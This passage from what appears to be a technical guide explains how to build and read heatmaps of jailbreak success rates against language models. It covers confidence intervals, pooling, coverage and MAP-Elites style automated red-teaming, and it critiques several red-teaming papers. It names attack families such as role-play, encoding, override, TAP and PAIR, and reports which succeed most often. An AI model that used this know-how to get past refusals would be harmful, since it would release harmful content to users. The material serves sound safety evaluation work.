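| Role-play | 12 (30%) | 10 (25%) | 2 (5%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Encoding | 2 (5%) | 1 (2.5%) | 0 (0%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
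| Override | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (5%) | 0 (0%) | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
| Wrapper | 11 (27.5%) | 8 (20%) | 1 (2.5%) | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| All attacks | 28 of 160 (17.5%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 3 of 160 (1.9%) | 52 of 480 (10.8%) |

Role-play and wrapper attacks account for 44 of the 52 successes, and weapons for only three. Hardly any of the cells have a success rate close to the overall rate of 10.8%.

### What the cells count

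Every cell in model A's table gives a rate per attempt, but real tables often mix units. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. One attack family, TAP, uses a second language model to build a tree of prompts and discard the weak ones. Another, H4RM3L, applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding or splitting up the text. Against Claude Opus 4.8, TAP succeeded in 8.52% of cases and H4RM3L in 0.17%.

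The TAP figure counts each request once, however many prompts the search tried. The H4RM3L figure counts each disguise separately, which gives 46,956 attempts. If its 80 successes all came from different requests, H4RM3L succeeded on about 1% of the requests. TAP's success rate per request is therefore at least eight times H4RM3L's, although the table suggests it is fifty times as high. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks.

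Attack success rates also depend on how empty responses are counted. Claude Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to 56.1% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. An empty response can't be harmful, so Franco counts it as a failed attack. Counted this way, TAP succeeded in 5.0% of cases against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An owner who wants to know how often harmful text gets out needs the rates for all attempts. The rates for answered attempts are more useful for judging how a model behaves when it does reply.

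### How uncertain each cell is

If model A's true rate for role-play and fraud were 20%, 12 successes in 40 attempts would not be very surprising. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Applied to some of model A's cells, it gives:

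| Successes in 40 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| 11 | 27.5% | 16% to 43% |
| 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |

The table gives no reason to think that role-play works better than wrapper attacks for fraud. Role-play probably does work better for fraud (18% to 45%) than for weapons (1% to 17%). A cell with no successes could still have a true rate of almost 9%, which is higher than the observed rate in seven of the other cells, though most of those rates are uncertain too.

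Many reports use a simpler interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

For 0 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. For 1 in 40, it runs from −2% to 7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They also warn that parts of a large benchmark can still be small, so the 480 attempts on model A don't help much with a cell that has 40.

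Narrower intervals require many more attempts. With 160 attempts and the same 30% rate, the interval for role-play and fraud would run from 23% to 37%, about half as wide as before. Running 160 attempts for each of the twelve cells would take 1,920 attempts.

All these intervals assume independent attempts. Suppose the 40 attempts in the cell are four wordings of each of ten requests, and the four wordings always succeed or fail together. The cell then holds ten independent results, three of them successes, and the interval widens to 11–60%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails in small samples, and they favour Bayesian models that include the clusters explicitly.

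Published tables can have far fewer results per cell. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-use agents, divides 50 cases among seven categories. Service disruption has the highest success rate on all three models tested, at 100%, 75% and 75%, but three of the categories contain only two to four cases each. One different outcome would change the rate in those small categories by 25 to 50 percentage points, and *SIR* acknowledges that they need more cases. The Wilson interval for four successes in four attempts starts at 51%.

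MLCommons withholds this level of detail. Maple and colleagues publish results for each model, and for each harm averaged over models, but not for each combination of model and harm. They had decided that such sensitive results need margins of error, and they could have calculated the error from sampling but not the error from their judge.

### The worst cell usually looks worse than it is

Readers look at the darkest cell first, but its measured success rate is likely to be higher than its true rate because of chance. Suppose all twelve cells had the same true rate of 10.8%, or about 4.3 expected successes in 40 attempts. On average, chance alone would give the worst cell 7.7 successes (19%) and the best about 1.5 (4%). The heatmap would then show clear differences between cells that were equally vulnerable.

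Model A's map has more contrast than that. If all the cells were equal, the chance of any of them reaching 12 successes would be about 1%. So the cells differ, but the 30% is probably too high, because the tester picked that cell for having the largest value. An engineer who retests only that cell after a repair should expect some improvement even if the repair did nothing. Retesting the cell before the repair, with new attempts, gives a fairer starting point.

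Pooling reduces the problem by using information from the other cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives a standard version called empirical Bayes, which pulls each cell towards the average:

$$\hat\mu_a = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \mu).$$

Here $Z_a$ is the observed rate in cell $a$, $\mu$ the average rate, $\sigma_a^2$ the variance due to chance within the cell, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true rates between cells. Estimates for noisier cells move further toward $\mu$. In model A, the observed rates have a variance of 0.0129. Chance accounts for about 0.0021 of this (using one average value for all cells), which leaves 0.0108 for $\tau^2$. The fraction is 0.84, and the estimate for role-play and fraud falls from 30% to about 27%. With only ten attempts per cell and the same true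 differences, the estimate would fall to about 22%.

A tester can also estimate a cell from its row and column totals. Weapons requests rarely succeed against model A with any attack, and encoding rarely works for any harm, so encoded weapons requests should succeed even less often. Multiplying the row total by the column total and dividing by the grand total gives 3 × 3 / 52, or about 0.2 successes in 40 attempts (0.4%). Pulling the cell's observed rate of zero towards the overall average would give about 2%. The row-and-column estimate looks more sensible here, because the same calculation comes within one success of the observed count in all twelve cells.

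Real models can be less orderly. In Franco's results for Opus 4.8, child safety was the weakest category under TAP, at 18.6%. Under PAP, which rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, child safety reached only 2.9%, well below cybersecurity's 7.0%. Based on the row and column totals for these two attacks, PAP should have had about 42 successes on child safety, but it had 22. Pooling makes such exceptions harder to see, and a cell with more successes than expected could be the failure the owner most needs to see. Franco's cells each have hundreds of requests, so the raw rates are good enough. Where cells are small, the map can show the pooled rate with the raw count beside it.

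*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) pools test results using a regression in which attack technique, kind of harm and language shift the odds of success. The regression lets the effects of technique and harm differ between languages, and its assumptions shrink extreme estimates only slightly. This approach preserves more of the exceptions but needs more data.

### Colours

The tester now has to turn rates into colours. Here are two schemes applied to model A:

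| Scheme | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from 30%, amber from 10% | 8 cells | 3 cells | 1 cell |
| Red from 20%, amber from 5% | 4 cells | 4 cells | 4 cells |

A third of the map is red under the stricter scheme, but only one cell is red under the more lenient one, and one fewer successful attack would turn that cell amber. Its interval, 18% to 45%, spans both the red and amber ranges, so the sharp border between them comes from the scheme.

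A continuous scale from pale to dark avoids sudden jumps, but it still needs fixed endpoints. Some plotting software gives the darkest colour to the highest value in the table. A model whose worst cell is 3% would then look as bad as model A, and a repaired model could look no better than before.

Pale cells can also result from shallow testing. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reproduced standard practice by sampling three responses to each prompt. Most cells in the resulting heatmap were pale, and the models looked much alike. If a prompt draws a harmful response 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three independent tries will produce none.

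The colour must also have one meaning. The dashboard in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* displays success rates "color-coded by severity", where severity could mean how high the rate is or how grave the harm would be. On a map coloured by harm, the weapons column would be dark for every model, however rarely the attacks worked. If both matter, the tester can print the rate as a number and mark grave harms in the column heading.

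### Merging cells and subtracting the baseline

A tester with too few attempts per cell can merge categories, but this hides differences between them. If model A's fraud and weapons columns become "crime", the role-play cell shows 14 successes in 80 attempts, or 17.5%, which understates the rate for fraud and overstates it for weapons. In Franco's data, across TAP and persuasion, Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 9.5% of attempts in the category "decision and cognitive", but on 45.6% in psychological manipulation, one of its eight subcategories. The subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests, so a model can fail often in a small one without much effect on the category's rate.

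Another choice is whether to show the success rate or its rise over the baseline rate. Suppose model A also received 40 plain requests for each harm and gave harmful responses to 2 about fraud (5%), 8 about privacy (20%) and none about weapons. The role-play row then changes as follows:

| Role-play | Fraud | Privacy | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Rise over baseline | 25 points | 5 points | 5 points |

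Fraud and privacy look almost equally weak by success rate, but role-play adds few failures on privacy. The engineer should probably start with the model's ordinary refusals on privacy requests. A map showing only the rise from role-play would make privacy look as safe as weapons. MLCommons calls this rise the resilience gap and publishes it alongside both rates.

The difference between two rates from small samples is also less certain than either rate. If the two sets of attempts are independent, the 5-point rise for privacy has an interval from about −13 to +23 points. Sending the same requests with and without the attack usually narrows this interval, because differences between requests cancel out.

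### Unequal testing effort

Testers often spend more attempts on some cells than on others, either because they follow up on successes or because some attacks take more resources to run. This skews the overall rate, though the rates within cells remain reliable if the attempts in each cell are still a fair sample. Suppose a tester had made 100 attempts in each of model A's four weakest cells and ten in each of the other eight. The total would still be 480 attempts, but with the same cell rates the overall rate would be about 22% instead of 10.8%.

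Uneven effort can also reverse a comparison between rows. Role-play has a higher success rate than wrapper attacks for all three harms. Now give role-play 40 extra attempts on weapons and wrapper attacks 40 extra attempts on fraud, leaving all the cell rates unchanged:

| | Fraud | Privacy | Weapons | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 12 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 4 of 80 | 26 of 160 (16%) |
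| Wrapper | 22 of 80 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 31 of 160 (19%) |

Wrapper attacks now appear stronger because the tester used them more often on an easier target. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attacks collected in a game with several levels of defence, had the same problem with its raw success rates because players had tried different kinds of attack on different levels and language models. The study estimates how often each kind would succeed if attackers had to use it against a randomly chosen combination of level and model. For model A, the simplest equivalent is to average the three cell rates in each row, which again gives 20% for role-play and 17% for wrapper attacks.

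Averaging can't correct for differences in the quality of the attempts. Franco used one attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a different one against Fable 5.1 some months later. Part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may therefore come from the attacker, even though the three models' maps look directly comparable. Franco acknowledges this and treats the direction of the difference as more reliable than its size.

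### Untested cells

An untested cell needs its own mark, such as grey shading or hatching. If it is left white or green, readers will mistake it for a success rate of zero. Franco's tables use "n/r" or a dash for combinations that were not run. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community of security practitioners, recommends that testers report untested categories explicitly because "coverage gaps are findings".

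Coverage is the share of a map's cells in which the tester tried at least one attack. Franco's map has 40 cells for each model, one for each combination of four attack families and ten kinds of harm. It covers 38 of them for Opus 4.8, 35 for Fable 5 and 20 for Fable 5.1. The 20 untested cells for Fable 5.1 include the whole row for PAIR, an attack that succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Opus 4.8. Coverage of 100% means only that the tester tried every cell on that map, and adding a row for a newly discovered attack would lower it.

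Some cells cover only part of their category. Against Opus 4.8 on information and politics, the PAIR campaign skipped some subcategories and made about 150 requests to TAP's 540, judging by the counts printed beside the rates. PAIR's success rate was 9.3% and TAP's was 5.4%, but the gap could come entirely from which subcategories PAIR skipped. Printing the number of attempts in every cell makes such problems easy to spot.

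### Heatmaps and risk matrices

A vulnerability heatmap is easy to confuse with a risk matrix, which is also a coloured table. The axes of a risk matrix are ratings of likelihood and severity, usually from low to high, and the assessor places each hazard in the cell that matches its ratings. The assessor chooses the colours by judgment before placing any hazard (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*). In a vulnerability heatmap, the axes are unordered categories and the colours come from the test results.

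Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of hazard pairs, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix from an American military standard that ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order. Cox's most serious criticism is that matrices can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as severity rises, because the ratings lead to worse decisions than chance would.

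A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show this. Let frequency and severity run from 0 to 1, call values above 0.5 high, and define risk as frequency times severity. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75:

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 (high) | 0.05 (low) | Medium | 0.035 |
| Y | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.140 |

Y has four times the risk of X but a lower rating. On this line, every hazard rated low has a higher risk than every hazard rated medium, because the medium ones all have a risk below 0.125 and the low ones all have a risk of at least 0.125.

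Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix ranked none of the twelve in the wrong order. The low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in this case, and that risk matrices should be only one input to a decision. The test was fairly undemanding, since none of the real infections fell into the high-risk categories.

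The criticism applies to a heatmap as soon as someone turns its success rates into likelihood ratings and adds severity. Developers train models hardest against the gravest requests, so success rates may well fall as severity rises, as they do for model A. This pattern doesn't always hold, and Opus 4.8 was weakest against TAP on child safety. A success rate also leaves out how often attackers try, so it isn't the likelihood of harm. An owner who wants to combine rate, frequency and severity should multiply numerical estimates and show the uncertainty instead of reading a rating from a coloured grid.

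Research on how people read risk matrices may also help with heatmap design. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. A matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text. When each step on an axis stood for a fivefold increase, people understood the matrix better if the labels grew the same way (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than if they ran from 1 to 5. Participants in the first experiment were members of the British public judging flood risks, so the results may not carry over to engineers. Still, a heatmap with colour bands of 0–1%, 1–5% and 5–25% should probably print those percentages, not grades from 1 to 3.

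### Classifiers: robust accuracy by class

For an image classifier, the equivalent table has a row for each class and a column for each perturbation budget or type of attack. Each cell gives the robust accuracy for pictures of that class. The best CIFAR-10 entry on the early RobustBench leaderboard had an average robust accuracy of about 66%. A model could get the same average over ten equally large classes while failing on every picture in one class and having 73% robust accuracy on the rest.

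Small samples distort this table in the same way. If a classifier had a true robust accuracy of 66% in all ten classes and a tester used 100 pictures of each, the lowest-scoring class would average about 59%. With 1,000 pictures of each, it would average about 64%. Subgroups within classes, such as cats photographed at night, have even fewer pictures, and pooling helps there as it does for attacks on language models.

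Each class's ordinary accuracy should appear beside its robust accuracy, just as the baseline rate should appear beside the success rate. Suppose attacks lower a classifier's accuracy from 75% to 40% on cats and from 95% to 60% on trucks. Accuracy under attack is lower on cats, but both classes lost 35 points, and the 20-point gap between them existed before the attacks. Each cell is also only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so if the attack works badly on one class, that class will look more robust than it is.

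### Failures that have no cell

A table can only contain failures that fit its categories. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that refused typed requests but often complied when they placed the instructions over an image. A heatmap from a text-only test would show no failures for that model. An "other" row can record such discoveries, but its success rate means little because it isn't based on a defined set of attacks.

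Combined attacks are a more systematic gap. Suppose model A almost always refuses encoded requests and override attacks when each is used alone, but complies 60% of the time when an attacker uses both. Neither row shows this. If the log contains combined attempts, a rule that files each attack under its dominant mechanism will mix them with ordinary ones. Adding a row for every pair of model A's four attack families would create 18 new cells and take 720 more attempts, more than the whole original test. Ten families would make 45 pairs, not counting attacks that combine three. A map of attack type against transform covers one kind of pair, but it needs a third dimension to show the harm as well.

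Order and timing are also hard to show in a table. OWASP AI Exchange notes that a model's resistance in a single exchange does not predict its resistance over a long conversation, and recommends testing the two separately. A tester can add a row for long conversations, but one cell can't show at which turn the model failed or which earlier messages led to the failure. Automated search can look for failures without fixing the categories in advance, and can produce maps that aren't tables.

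## How automated search maps failure regions

The testers in the previous section chose the attack goals and attack families in advance. A search program instead generates test inputs as it runs, using earlier results to choose what to try next. Most search programs look for the single worst response, but a mapping program looks for the worst response of each kind, and a tester can draw the results as a heatmap.

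### MAP-Elites

The usual mapping method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced for problems such as robot design. An ordinary optimisation program returns one very fast robot. MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot it can find for every combination of, say, height and weight, so the engineer also learns how speed depends on both. It works as follows:

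1. The user chooses a score (speed) and a few coordinates (height and weight).
2. The program divides the range of each coordinate into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
3. It generates some random designs, measures the score and coordinates of each, and stores it in the matching cell. If two designs belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
4. It picks a stored design at random and alters it.
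5. It measures the altered design, which may belong in a different cell. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the program stores the new design there and discards the old one.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

In a security test, the designs are prompts, the coordinates describe the prompt, such as its length or formality, and the score measures how harmful the model's response was. A high score is bad here, and each cell keeps the most harmful result found.

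The colour of a cell therefore has a different meaning from the success rates in the previous section. Take three imaginary cells, where a score above 0.5 counts as a failure:

| Cell | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.9 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.1 |

A and B get the same colour, although the model fails 160 times as often in A as in B. C looks safe after a single attempt. The chance that a cell shows a failure grows with the number of attempts, as the success rate per goal does, but here the number of attempts varies from cell to cell and the map does not normally show it.

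Mouret and Clune note that some cells may stay empty, either because the program failed to find a design with those coordinates or because no such design exists. For example, a robot can't be two metres tall and weigh ten grams, and a very short prompt can't contain a long story.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) adapted MAP-Elites to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their search program filled in a grid of ten preset risk categories by ten preset attack styles. One language model rewrote stored prompts, and another judged whether the target's response to the new prompt was more unsafe than its response to the prompt already in the cell. The program kept whichever prompt had drawn the more unsafe response.

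Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores partly because a fixed scale has a maximum. Once a stored prompt reaches it, a more harmful prompt can't score higher. They also chose the cell before writing each prompt, instead of classifying the finished prompt, because classification can be inaccurate. Choosing the cell first let them direct more of the search at cells where it had found nothing serious yet.

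After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures, which the paper calls attack success rates, are shares of the prompts that survived selection. Each of the 100 cells had about 20 tries on average. If every try had succeeded independently 12% of the time, about 92% of the cells would have contained a success. But the search improves on its own results, so the tries were not independent, and the true rate per attempt can't be calculated from the 92% and could be quite different from 12%.

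The search benefited from moving between cells. It found fewer successful attacks when the researchers altered prompts only within their own cell, or wrote new ones from scratch instead of using the stored prompts. Models trained on the stored prompts also became harder to attack.

### A map with continuous axes

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, February 2026) replaced the categories with two numerical scales. The first measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from 0 (plainly) to 1 (through metaphor or a hypothetical case). The second measures how much authority the writer claims, from 0 (none) to 1 (an administrator or expert). A language model places each prompt on both scales. Each scale has 25 intervals, so together they form a grid of 625 cells.

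Munshi and colleagues score harm from 0 to 1, a measure they call Alignment Deviation, and count anything above 0.5 as a failure. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assess each response for ten kinds of harm, and the score is the highest of the ten. A cell therefore holds the worst result across every prompt tried there and every kind of harm. They started from 100 prompts and made 15,000 queries to each of three models: Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini.

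| Model | Filled cells | Coverage | Failing cells | Mean score | Highest score | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.0% | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.3% | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.3% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 213.2 |

Coverage in these searched maps is the share of cells in which the program stored a result. Munshi and colleagues conclude that Llama-3-8B fails almost everywhere, GPT-OSS-20B fails in scattered patches, and GPT-5-Mini never fails. The counts of failing cells suggest the same order, but several other summaries are misleading.

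The QD-Score (quality-diversity score) is the sum of the scores in all filled cells, or equivalently the number of filled cells times their mean score. It is about 452 × 0.472 = 213 for GPT-5-Mini and about 227 × 0.730 = 166 for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper's text gives GPT-5-Mini the lowest QD-Score, which contradicts its own table. The sum makes sense for comparing two search programs on the same model, because a good program fills many cells with high scores. When used to compare models, however, it ranks GPT-5-Mini, with 452 mediocre results and no failing cells, as worse than GPT-OSS-20B, with 146 serious failures and 81 milder results.

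### What blank cells can hide

PAIR, the attack that rewrites a request in response to the target's answers, filled 63.2% of the GPT-OSS-20B grid with the same number of queries as MAP-Elites. At least 168 of the 398 cells that MAP-Elites left blank were therefore reachable, although Munshi and colleagues suggest that its low coverage shows that large parts of the map are hard for their search to reach. PAIR found only 73 failing cells, half as many as MAP-Elites. Failures made up 18.5% of the cells PAIR filled and 64.3% of those MAP-Elites filled, so the failing share of filled cells depends heavily on the search program.

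Coverage differs between models, which is odd because the coordinates describe the prompt, so the same prompt belongs in the same cell whatever the model answers. Some difference could arise because each search builds on its own stored prompts. The paper also lists a quality threshold of 0.05 for empty cells, without explaining it. If the program doesn't store results below that threshold, the cells where a model responded most safely will stay blank, and low coverage could be a sign of safety.

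This possibility matters most for the defences that Munshi and colleagues tested. With one of them in place, the map of Llama-3-8B changed as follows (the counts under the defence are calculated from the percentages):

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 (63.0%) | about 117 (18.7%) |
| Failing cells | 370 | about 107 |
| Failing share of filled cells | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Failing share of all 625 cells | 59.2% | about 17% |

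Munshi and colleagues report that only 27.3% of the originally failing cells still failed under a defence that rewrites prompts according to written principles. Someone who reads only the third row will conclude that this defence hardly works, because it shows the failing share of filled cells. If safe results go unrecorded, they drop out of the denominator, and that share stays high however good the defence is.

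Before calling this an improvement, an owner needs to know why the other cells are blank. A cell may be blank because the program tried it 30 times and got 30 refusals, which is evidence about the model, or because the program never tried it. Storing the number of attempts in each cell, including those that produced harmless responses, would separate the two cases. With the defence switched on, the tester should also resend the prompts that made the model fail earlier, and then run a new search, because attackers will look for new prompts when they meet the defence.

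The colours add to the confusion because white means safe in the paper's heatmaps but unexplored in a second set of maps drawn from the same data, where safe cells are green.

One entry in the comparison of search methods can't be right either. GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to the request, is listed as finding 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B with 7.2% coverage, but that coverage amounts to only 45 cells.

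### The ceiling at 0.50

GPT-5-Mini never scores above 0.50, and it reaches exactly 0.50 under MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP. Munshi and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the model's strong safety training, but it is suspicious that three different searches stopped at the same round number, which is also the threshold for failure. GCG also reached exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, which scores up to 1.00 under other attacks.

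The scoring formula may explain the ceiling. For each kind of harm, a judge returns a vote (safe or unsafe) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The harm score appears to be the average of the two, although the paper doesn't give the formula. If an unsafe vote counts as 1 and a safe vote as 0, a response with no unsafe votes can score at most (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50.

GPT-5-Mini's mean of 0.47 would then be strange, because the judges would have voted "safe" while giving the worst kind of harm an average confidence score of about 0.94. Perhaps the score measures confidence in the vote, whether safe or unsafe, so that a firm refusal gets nearly 0.50. In that case, the "moderate deviation" on GPT-5-Mini's map would reflect very safe responses. Publishing the votes and confidence scores separately would show whether this is correct.

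On either reading, the judges probably cast no unsafe votes on the stored responses, which is good evidence for GPT-5-Mini within the limits of the search. But the distance between 0.47 and the threshold has no clear meaning. If Munshi and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.45, at least 44% of the filled cells would have failed, because the mean is 0.472 and no cell exceeds 0.50.

Chance also affects these maps. Munshi and colleagues repeated the search three times on each of five other models, using a smaller query budget, and the results varied widely between runs. The three main maps may be more stable because the program had more queries, but small differences between them are not worth interpreting.

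### When neighbouring cells form a region

Munshi and colleagues argue that failures form "attraction basins", connected areas in which many different prompts lead to similar harmful responses. If they are right, an engineer who finds one failure can expect others nearby and try to repair the whole area. A patch of red cells supports this claim only if the axes are meaningful, the program places prompts reliably, and the model behaves similarly between the sampled points.

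A prompt about fraud and a prompt about malware belong in the same cell if they are equally indirect and make the same claim to authority. Two adjacent red cells could therefore contain failures on unrelated subjects, and a repair for one might not help with the other. To check whether the failures are related, an engineer could read the stored prompts from both cells, or hold the subject constant and vary only indirectness and claimed authority.

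Each cell is only 0.04 wide, so if the language model that assigns the coordinates is off by 0.1, the prompt lands two or three cells away from where it belongs. Rounding may be an even bigger problem. A language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 may well answer in steps of 0.05, which allows only 21 values per axis. Prompts could then fill at most 21 × 21 = 441 of the 625 cells, or 70.6%. The highest coverage in the study was 72.3%, just above this limit.

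Rounding could also explain one of the paper's main findings. All three maps have horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of authority, and Munshi and colleagues infer that models have thresholds for recognising authority. On Llama-3-8B, they report narrow safe channels at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. If authority scores are rounded to steps of 0.05 and the axis is divided into 25 equal intervals, no prompt would land between 0.16 and 0.20, 0.36 and 0.40, 0.56 and 0.60, or 0.76 and 0.80. Three of these four gaps are close to the reported channels. If the plotting software treated the empty rows as low scores, it would have drawn safe channels where no prompts had been tested. It would have done so for every model, because the same kind of scorer placed all the prompts. Testing new prompts written for those levels of authority would show whether the channels are real.

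The last assumption is smoothness, meaning that small changes to a prompt cause small changes in the score. A tester who colours in a whole area relies on this, because a grid of samples can't show what happens between them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, gives a reason to doubt it. The experiment mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same kind of grid and filled 82 cells. The steepest change between two cells was 23.63 per unit of distance, and the most this grid could record is 25. Over the 0.04 between neighbouring cells, 23.63 is a jump of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. All ten cells on the border between safe and unsafe had scores at least 0.375 away from the threshold of 0.5.

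Bhatt and colleagues expect the gap to disappear on a finer grid, which it would if the underlying surface is continuous. But the measurements look more like a sudden jump. A continuous surface can be drawn through any finite number of points, so being able to draw one is not evidence that the model behaves smoothly.

Keeping only the worst result in each cell can also make scattered failures look like a region. On Llama-3-8B, the search averaged 38 queries per filled cell (15,000 queries over 394 cells). If 7% of attempts failed regardless of their coordinates, about 94% of cells would contain a failure after 38 attempts, and the map would be almost solid red, as the real one is. Llama-3-8B may well fail much more often than 7% of the time, but a map of worst results can't distinguish widespread weakness from isolated failures found through many tries.

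A tester can distinguish failure regions from single bad prompts by choosing some red cells, writing new prompts with the same coordinates, and sending each one the same number of times. If most of a cell's new prompts fail, the cell belongs to a failure region. If only the stored prompt fails, the tester has found a single bad prompt.

### Whether an input defence can remove a region

Munshi and colleagues also claim that no continuous defence applied to the input can completely remove such regions. The proof is in *The Defense Trilemma*. It concerns a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Let $f(x)$ be the harm score for prompt $x$, $\tau$ the threshold, and $D(x)$ the rewritten prompt. The proof has these premises:

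- The space of prompts is connected, meaning roughly that it is all in one piece.
- It contains both safe prompts, with $f(x) < \tau$, and unsafe ones, with $f(x) > \tau$.
- Both $f$ and $D$ are continuous, so very similar prompts get very similar scores and very similar rewrites.
- The defence leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.

As a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe, its score first reaches the threshold $\tau$ at some prompt $z$. The defence $D$ leaves the safe prompts just before $z$ unchanged. Because $D$ is continuous, it must leave $z$ unchanged too, so $D(z) = z$ and the score stays at $\tau$. A continuous defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged therefore can't bring every score strictly below the threshold.

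This theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it can apply to a defence that removes every failure. Suppose that prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, that $f(x) = x$, and that $\tau = 0.5$. A defence that moves every prompt above 0.5 to 0.5 is continuous and leaves all the safe prompts unchanged, and the theorem applies to it. No score then exceeds 0.5, so no failures remain under the definition used by Munshi and colleagues, who count only scores above 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the result is harmless if responses at the threshold are harmless.

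For failures above the threshold to survive, the score has to rise steeply. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a prompt $x$ remains unsafe if

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell\,(K+1)\,\text{dist}(x,z).$$

Here $K$ limits how much the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and $\ell$ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that its rewrites produce. Because the defence leaves $z$ unchanged, it can move $x$ by at most $(K+1)\,\text{dist}(x,z)$, which lowers the score of $x$ by at most $\ell$ times that distance. If the score of $x$ exceeds the threshold by more than this amount, it stays above the threshold after the rewrite.

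The condition depends on the defence as well as the model. In the example on the line, $\ell$ and $K$ are both 1, so a prompt at 0.6 is guaranteed to survive only if its score is above 0.7, but its score is 0.6. More generally, no prompt satisfies the condition if the defence moves prompts in the direction in which the score changes fastest. The theorem guarantees surviving failures only when the score rises much faster towards the unsafe region than it changes along the defence's path.

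The experiments add little support for the theorem. In three of them the "defence" changed nothing, so the same cells had to fail before and after. In another, the defence moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell. The theorem predicted that three cells would still fail, and they did, along with 65 others. Bhatt and colleagues also report that a related lower limit on the score, $\tau - LK\,\text{dist}(x,z)$, held in all 82 cells, where $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere. But with their measured slope and $K = 1$, this limit is already about −0.45 one cell away from $z$, and since scores can't be negative, it was almost bound to hold.

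They then simulated defences that can jump, moving each prompt up to a fixed number of cells towards safety:

| Maximum move, in cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells still failing | 66 | 55 | 47 | 29 | 3 | 0 |

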